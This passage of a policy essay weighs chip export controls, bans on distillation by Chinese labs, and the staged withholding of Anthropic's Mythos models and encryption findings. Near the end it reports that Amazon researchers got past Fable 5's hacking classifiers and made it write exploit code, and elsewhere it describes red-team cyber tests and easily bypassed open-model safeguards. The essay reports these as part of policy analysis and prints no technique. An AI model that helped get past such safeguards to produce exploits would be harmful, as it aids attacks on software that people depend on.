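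The Chinese state was already spending heavily on chips before the controls, and Anthropic mentions two efforts that began years earlier, the Made in China 2025 programme and a national investment fund. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese customers more than that of the state. A company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to accept Huawei's weaker chips and less familiar software, but a company that fears losing its supply has a reason to switch, and its orders then pay for the next generation of Chinese chips. However, Rhodium Group describes the Chinese government as trying to do without American chips even when they are available. If so, selling more of them would not keep China dependent for long.

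Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies may rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group varies the growth of Chinese chipmaking separately from American policy, but readers can also use the table to test Huang's argument. If strict controls cause fast growth and looser ones keep it slow, the American advantage in 2030 is 5 under either policy. Strict controls still give a larger advantage in 2027, but after 2030 the United States would face a stronger Chinese industry and have less left to deny it. Strict controls would then help the American lead for about three years and may reverse some of that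 gain later. If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same rate either way, strict controls are better for the American lead throughout.

Controls on chipmaking tools carry a similar risk if the United States acts alone. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2024) examines how toolmakers in other countries used American restrictions to win Chinese customers, much as European companies gained from the satellite rules. It recommends fewer unilateral controls and more incentives for allies to join in. The argument is weaker for EUV machines because those machines have no alternative supplier.

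A shortage of chips also pushes developers to get more from each one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' turn towards other kinds of progress partly to this shortage and partly to government policy. Anthropic replies that efficient methods multiply the value of computing power but cannot replace it, and that finding them takes many experiments. A more efficient Chinese developer is still at a disadvantage against an American one that learns the same methods and has six times the chips, but it can reach a dangerous level of capability with fewer chips than regulators expected. Efficient methods also remain useful after a ban ends.

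It is harder to measure whether controls have made the rivalry worse. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the Trump administration from fully enforcing the controls. In the 2013 race model, a larger lead makes the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. By that standard, a ban that doubled the American lead would reduce the danger unless it also at least doubled China's enmity. That limit is fairly generous, but it is hard to check whether a ban stays within it.

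### What the lead would be used for

Converting computing power into time gives a rough estimate of the delay from strict enforcement. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a sixfold advantage equals about 15 months of growth, and a twelvefold advantage adds another six months. But the present lead in models is only four to nine months, so an advantage in chips seems to produce a much shorter lead in capability. If the same proportion holds, strict enforcement would add only about one and a half to three and a half months. It might add more if American companies also stopped rivals from copying their models. Even the full six months would bring the lead to 10 to 15 months, at the low end of Anthropic's target.

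The value of a lead over China depends on how American companies use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are often only weeks apart, and a ban on chips for China does not reduce their fear of each other, so they could spend the whole lead racing among themselves. But the lead would also make it less risky for them to accept a common rule. In Gan's model, a common rule that adds even 12 months greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe. American companies could follow such a rule without being overtaken if they had a 12-month lead over China, but not if they had a four-month lead.

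In the earlier yardstick example, the leader lost 13 units from the restriction. Each month of delay gave it 2 units of advantage over the rival and reduced the danger to everyone by 1 unit. If the leader spends none of the time on safety and the delay does not make the rival's AI safer either, the shared benefit disappears. The restriction then has to delay the rival by six and a half months for the leader to break even, up from four and a third. No delay is long enough for the two sides together to break even, because the rival loses whatever advantage the leader gains.

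Anthropic would object that this treats an American and a Chinese advantage as equally good for the world. If Chinese leadership in AI would mean more repression in many countries, preventing it has value even if nobody becomes more careful. That is a serious argument for the controls, but it depends on how the United States would use its own advantage. Preventing Chinese leadership also does not make American companies any less likely to lose control of the AI they build.

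## Barring rivals from AI models to prevent copying

A Chinese developer that cannot get American chips can still learn from American models by asking them questions. American companies have therefore tried to keep Chinese developers from using their models at all, and some officials and researchers want the government to help.

### How copying lowers a follower's costs

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, which can also grade the student's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about companies that use distillation to copy a competitor's model against its terms of use.

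AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small academic example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. They could reuse the examples without querying OpenAI's models again.

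Copying saves money because much of the leader's spending goes on finding out what works. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, not for a model's final training. A follower can skip some of these experiments even without access to the leader's model, because it can read published research and knows that the goal is achievable. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

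If followers need less computing power for experiments, they should be able to use a larger share of their total for final training. Epoch AI found this pattern at the Chinese company MiniMax but not at Z.ai, so the evidence is inconclusive.

### When a ban is worth the lost sales

Suppose a leader spends 100 to develop a new capability. A follower can match it for 20 with access to the leader's model and for 60 without it. If the follower can spend 5 a month, it catches up in 4 months with access and in 12 without. A ban that works therefore extends the leader's lead by 8 months. If each extra month is worth 3 to the leader, the ban is worth 24, and the leader should keep selling only if the customers it would otherwise bar would bring in more than 24 in profit.

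If the follower has a 75% chance of getting access despite the ban, the ban's expected value falls to 6. The value also falls to 6 if the follower can spend 20 a month, because the follower then needs only 1 month with access and 3 months without.

Barring a rival from a model achieves almost nothing if another company sells that rival an equally good one. The first company to impose a ban therefore loses customers and gains little until its competitors do the same. A government could solve this problem by requiring all of them to impose the ban. It might also value delaying the rival more than the companies do, if it cares about military power as well as profit.

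### Company bans and accusations

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by firms based there or in other unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives two main reasons. Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and they could use Claude to develop competing models. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), this was the first time a major American AI company had publicly barred customers because of their ownership, and the ban could affect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

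The ban did not keep Chinese developers out. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign that used almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

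| Accused company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Date of accusation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | June 2026 |

OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February submission to a House committee, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not name the culprit.

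Anthropic explained in general terms how it had identified the companies. It said, for example, that account records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. It also said that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. These claims are specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. SCSP, an American think tank, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that all the counts come from the provider.

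The US government made broader accusations. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), adding StepFun and Z.AI to the four in the table. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government probably knew of it.

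The advisory lists the American models that each company supposedly copied. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August. Even if the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, the dates do not fit, which is a reason to be cautious about the rest of the list.

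Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's letter. China's commerce ministry has defended the accused companies. In July it denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for Alibaba's own models. In September the ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened to retaliate if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times.

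In private, Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

### What Washington has done and could do

Distillation is legal, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April 2026 the White House sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The White House promised to help American companies defend themselves and to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories.

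The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish unauthorised copying. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes further action. To improve detection, the government would assure companies that they can share warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law. To deter copying, the president would declare a national emergency and forbid American companies to provide AI services to designated foreign firms. If the copying continued, the government could cut those firms off from the American financial system.

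IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government consider putting the copiers on the Entity List, which would restrict their purchases of American goods, including chips. It also suggests examining whether a 2022 law against trade secret theft could apply. That law requires at least five of twelve listed sanctions, but the government would first have to argue that a model's abilities, as seen in its answers, are a trade secret. IAPS acknowledges that this would be a new interpretation.

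Financial sanctions could hurt a large company such as Alibaba far more than losing its Claude accounts would. They would also provoke China more, and it has already promised countermeasures. Stricter policing can harm honest customers too. The September advisory recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so a wrongly suspected customer could get worse answers without knowing it.

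### How much of China's progress copying explains

An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor among several. In April, Chan told a House committee that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress.

The volume of copied material can be large enough to matter. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. His team used about 20 billion for one stage of training an open model. But he thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, and warns that training a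 model on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes it worse.

Some skills also transfer better than others. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. The smallest scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%, but only 34% on hard science questions, where R1 scored 72%. From several such comparisons, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could let a follower get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. That would not close the gap for MiniMax and Z.ai, which together spent less than a tenth as much on computing power in 2025 as Anthropic did.

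Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. The developer has to run this training on its own chips. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that most large gains now come from this stage and that copied answers mainly give the new model a better start. DeepSeek showed early on that it could train a reasoning model without such a start, though less efficiently. The essay adds that American laboratories pay human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese laboratories, which copy because it is cheaper, could do the same if they lost access to American models. The author has an interest in the practice because Zyphra also distils other companies' models, but these points are easy to check.

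CNAS answers that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not invest so much in copying if it were not worthwhile. This shows that copying is worth what it costs, but it costs little, so the benefit could be modest. CNAS also acknowledges that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

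If copying lets Chinese companies manage with a third of the computing power they would otherwise need, the sixfold American advantage in computing power that Rhodium Group estimates is effectively twofold. If computing power doubles every six months, a twofold advantage is worth six months, which fits the actual American lead in models. On these rough assumptions, ending all copying would add more than nine months to that lead.

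But this attributes the entire gap between the advantage in chips and the lead in models to copying, though published research and skilled engineering could explain much of it. No ban would end all copying. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has copied an American model's skills, others can learn from that company's model. A realistic ban might therefore extend the American lead by a few months, and by less over time if it led China to build its own industry for expert training data.

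### Chinese limits on Chinese models

China may be starting to restrict its own models, although the evidence is thinner than for the American bans. In July 2026, the economist Mark Jamison cited reports that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models, which would let foreigners use them only under restrictive conditions. In *AI's new gatekeepers*, published the same month, Li (2026) wrote that governments increasingly wanted a say in when companies release leading models and who may use them. This evidence doesn't establish that China has an official review in force, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, that July.

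Some Chinese companies have become less open without any known order from the government. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, and Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, since it is hard to charge for a model that customers can download and run themselves. But Baidu moved the other way, giving up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

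Closing Chinese models to foreigners would have drawbacks within China. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that open models help China spread AI through its factories, which then produce data for improving it. A company cannot publish a model's weights for Chinese factories alone, because copies would soon cross the border. To keep foreigners out, Beijing would have to stop companies from publishing weights at all, which would leave domestic users dependent on a supplier.

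American companies would also lose out if they could no longer use Chinese open models. According to Chen and Li, nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off access, and DW reports that President Trump has threatened to do so. However, if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, American restrictions on dangerous models would stay effective longer, because criminals would have to wait longer for a free equivalent.

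### Whether Washington should open access instead

*Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the United States should respond to Chinese secrecy by selling its AI as widely as possible. In Jamison's view, America has led in technology by making its products indispensable abroad. More users bring a developer more data and feedback, and other firms build software around its models. If Washington bars foreign customers, they will turn to other suppliers and may not come back. The American satellite controls partly support this argument, though they probably cost the industry less than it claimed.

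Jamison accepts restrictions on adversarial governments and on capabilities with clear military uses. Jamison's argument is therefore mainly against barring customers in other countries, and Anthropic's ownership rule does not affect most of those customers.

Chinese models have many users abroad. Chen and Li report that on OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many companies' models, Chinese models had more weekly use than American ones for 19 straight weeks up to early September. OpenRouter's figures overstate their share of the world market, because most people who use Claude do not go through OpenRouter. Price explains much of their appeal. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, a small difference in quality is not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. Opening access would not win over customers who leave because American models are expensive.

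Anthropic replies to the case for openness that access to American models is one of the main things keeping Chinese laboratories close behind. In theory, sharing everything could slow a race by making it pointless to be first. But selling access gives followers only part of what the leader knows, so it helps them catch up while leaving the leader a reason to hurry.

The disagreement depends largely on whether a seller can tell customers from copiers. In the earlier example, keeping the follower out was worth 24. If selling to neutral countries earns a profit of 10 and raises the follower's chance of getting access by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is 6, so the sales are worthwhile. If the chance rises by 50 points, the expected loss is 12, which exceeds the profit. Jamison's case is strongest where companies can check who their customers are, and it gives little reason to serve Chinese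 laboratories directly.

A company could also reserve its strongest model for itself or a few trusted customers. It would give up much more revenue than under a regional ban, and rivals could still learn from the models it continued to sell. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic warned that copying Claude would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners.

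## Holding back a model or a finding so that defenders can prepare

A ban on Chinese customers is meant to protect a lead. A developer can also hold a model back from nearly everyone for a limited time, so that people can fix the weaknesses the model could exploit before other developers build one as capable. The same reasoning applies to dangerous findings.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and messages impersonating others. It first published a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, then larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

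Other developers needed about six months to catch up. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published one of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI used the time for research with outside institutions. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers thought text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

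The fears about GPT-2 therefore seem to have been exaggerated, but nobody could be sure of that in February, and the public lost little by waiting nine months for a text generator. OpenAI continued to hold back after the fears had faded. It never published the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, and sold access to it instead.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

The danger was more concrete in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic did not plan to release it generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access for defensive work to selected partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build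 or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

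Describing a flaw before developers have fixed it would help attackers, so for many unfixed flaws Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details. Nobody can work out the details from the code, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had them in April.

According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The month's total was almost 20 times their monthly average for that year.

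By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Many worked in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had barely covered, so most operators of essential services had spent eight weeks without access. Even 200 organisations are a small share of those at risk. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools.

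Finding flaws soon became easier than fixing them. Suppose the partners know of 10,000 flaws and can fix 1,500 a month. A four-month delay lets them fix 6,000, even if they find another 10,000 in that time. If they could fix flaws twice as fast, they would finish the original 10,000 in less than four months. Users then have to install the fixes, and each fix increases the danger for those who are slow to update, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn where the flaw was.

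### How long others took to match it

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it, so the test does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

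On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the stronger version partners received completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for GPT-5.5. That version also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed.

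A broader comparison, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The two models came out in the same month, so Anthropic seems to have led OpenAI by roughly four months of normal progress. That estimate is uncertain, because the likely range for Mythos Preview alone was 3 to 13 months ahead of trend.

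By July, four publicly available models with closed weights had completed AISI's 32-step attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. About three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the public could therefore use models that matched it on this test.

Chinese open-weight models took longer. The table shows how far several models got in the attack on average:

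| | Released | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, open weights) | June 2026 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open weights) | July 2026 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Partners only, April 2026 | 22 |
| Leading American models in July | – | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack, but its average result was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was five months older. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model released almost seven months earlier, according to AISI findings quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). If open models stay five to seven months behind, one would match Mythos Preview on this kind of attack between September and November 2026.

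Harder tests suggest a longer wait before other models match Mythos. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in the British and American tests of flaws in Chrome's code. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the model was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved none of the hardest challenges. These results cast doubt on Jamison's suggestion that a Chinese model released in June might equal Mythos in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was well behind Mythos, even though AISI found it was the best open model at cyber tasks at the time of its tests.

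The delay Anthropic gained therefore depends on the attacker. A criminal who could get around a commercial model's safeguards had to wait between a few weeks and three months for an American substitute. One who needed a model that no company could monitor probably had to wait at least five months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out that open models are also much cheaper to run and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. The danger may therefore grow quickly once a capable open model appears.

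Defenders can keep an advantage after that if they have access to the newest models. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five to seven months ahead can handle tasks two to three times as long. But a hospital with no access to the newest model, or no staff to use it, benefits little.

### Why the delay runs out

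The best AI models cost more to build each year, but matching any given level of ability gets cheaper as chips improve, developers find more efficient methods and knowledge spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. A government can try to keep rivals from having the best model, which stays expensive to build, or to keep criminals from ever having a model as good as Mythos Preview, which gets cheaper to build over time. Toner considers it a mistake to rely mainly on stopping the spread of such models for longer than a couple of years.

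Sytsma (2026) turns this into an economic model in the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Each actor, such as a company, a state or a criminal group, compares the value of a capability with the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more of them want it. A government or group of governments is willing to let some of them have it and has to stop the rest. The number it has to stop grows even if its policy doesn't change, and it may eventually have to do more enforcement than it can sustain.

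An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the cost of matching a capability halves every six months, and each halving doubles the number of actors willing to pay for it. Suppose also that the authorities accept two of these actors and can stop up to ten others.

| Months after the capability first appears | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
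| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 18 | 8 | 6 |
| 24 | 16 | 14 |

Enforcement fails by month 24. If export controls double the cost of the capability, every row shifts six months later and enforcement fails by month 30. Doubling the number of actors the authorities can stop also delays failure by about six months. Both delays are short because the number of willing actors keeps doubling.

But falling costs do not make failure certain. In Sytsma's model, failure requires several conditions to hold together, and policy can influence most of them. Sytsma recommends forms of enforcement whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. For example, checking a few large cloud providers might not cost much more when twice as many of their customers want a dangerous model. Such checks would work less well against people who run open models on their own machines.

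Sytsma's main advice is to use the time to protect the other inputs an attacker needs to turn the capability into harm. These may stay scarce after the models become common. In a cyberattack, one such input is an unfixed software flaw, so repairing software before others match Mythos Preview follows this advice well. The advice is harder to apply when defenders cannot remove the weakness, such as people's susceptibility to fraudulent messages written by a more persuasive model.

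The time left for repairs may be short. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products, but the open-weight results support their estimate of the time left.

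By autumn, developers were restricting particular abilities more than whole models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in September but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. In October, Anthropic created three levels of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on cyber work than other customers face, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of them. Ordinary customers can use a new model for everything else, so this approach prevents much less use than withholding the model did. But the protection now depends on software that can distinguish attacks from legitimate tests, and on checking who each professional is. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general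 release of Mythos-level abilities.

### Withholding a weakness in encryption

Developers can fix most software flaws without changing how the whole internet works. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is harder to fix, because it affects every program that uses the method. The lasting fix is to switch to another method, which can take years.

Anthropic has published some such findings. In July 2026, its researchers used Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a new method for proving that a message is genuine. They also found a better attack on a simplified form of AES, a widely used encryption method. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither finding affected systems in use. Publishing them therefore helped cryptographers without giving attackers a target.

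Later findings were more dangerous. On 2 December the US government urged organisations to switch quickly to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the request in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the government and consulted it about what to disclose.

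The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They withheld the names of the affected methods, the techniques they used and the exact dates of discovery. They also tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies brought forward their own switch to post-quantum encryption, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

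The time defenders gain depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which suggests that a third with a similar model could too. If other developers trail by five to seven months in this work, as open models do in simulated attacks, the two companies would complete their own switch about when others caught up. Most banks, hospitals and governments would probably take longer. The comparison is uncertain because skill at hacking does not necessarily predict skill at mathematics.

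Rivals now know from the announcement that a search is worthwhile, much as the Soviet Union knew after Hiroshima that a bomb would work. But it would be hard to persuade thousands of organisations to replace their encryption early without giving them a reason. An adversary may also have stored encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching methods protects only new messages, so the delay is the only protection for those already stored.

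Saying so little also caused alarm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of rumours that common forms of encryption had been broken and that banks might be exposed within days. Outside experts could not confirm or dismiss the rumours because they did not know which methods were weak or how badly. Publishing a hash of the findings, as Anthropic did for software flaws, would not have calmed the public, since nobody can check a hash against the findings until they are published.

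Some people responded by calling for limits on cryptographic research by American AI companies. The companies replied that theirs are not the only laboratories and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good argument for continuing to look for weaknesses, but it also implies that withholding the companies' findings can work only for a while.

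### The case against holding back

Project Glasswing gave some of the world's richest companies early use of a model that their smaller competitors could not buy. A security firm with access could find flaws that a firm without it would miss, and win customers as a result. Anthropic's defence is that these companies maintain software that everyone uses. It estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to Linux or a web browser also protects small businesses outside the project, if they install it. The defence is weaker for organisations that run old or specialised software, such as water companies, because the partners' repairs may never reach their systems.

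Restricting a model can also leave the public and rival governments unsure what AI can do. Theoretical work suggests that competing firms find it harder to hold back together when their capabilities are hidden. Anthropic avoided much of this problem with Mythos Preview by describing the model publicly and letting AISI test it. The encryption findings are more secret, and a foreign government may well assume the worst about them. Under the security dilemma, a rival government that fears for its own communications would have reason to speed up its research, even if the two companies are working only on defence.

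Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell is also good advertising. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so they gained from seeming powerful as well as responsible. Simon Willison, a developer independent of Anthropic, supported the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Later tests are better evidence, because outsiders had little to go on that day except Anthropic's account.

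Those tests support only part of what Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance at exploiting flaws but found it less clear how much better the model was at finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

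If older models could find many of these flaws, attackers with enough money already had part of the capability that Anthropic was withholding, and the restriction delayed them less than the tests of complete attacks suggest. Much of the benefit would then have come from paying defenders to look for flaws, which Anthropic could have done earlier with a public model. But attackers also have to exploit the flaws they find, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at that than the older models.

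Holding back Mythos Preview did not slow the development of stronger models. On 9 June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic introduced Mythos 5, which Epoch AI judged modestly better at cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A company therefore cannot avoid the problem just by leaving hacking out of a model's training. Anthropic could reply that it meant the restriction only to let defenders act first. Defenders can do that for each new model if they finish most of their repairs before the next one arrives, but in 2026 new models arrived every few months and repairs were already falling behind.

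## The June 2026 order against foreign use of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government issued an order that restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models for 18 days. Anthropic had decided for itself who could use Mythos Preview, an older model. The United States had previously applied export controls to AI chips, but never to the use of an AI model.

### From release to shutdown in three days

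On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests to it that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few of the partners it already trusted with Mythos Preview.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) describes a 24-hour scramble in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

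On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and within hours it shut off both models for everyone, though its older models stayed available.

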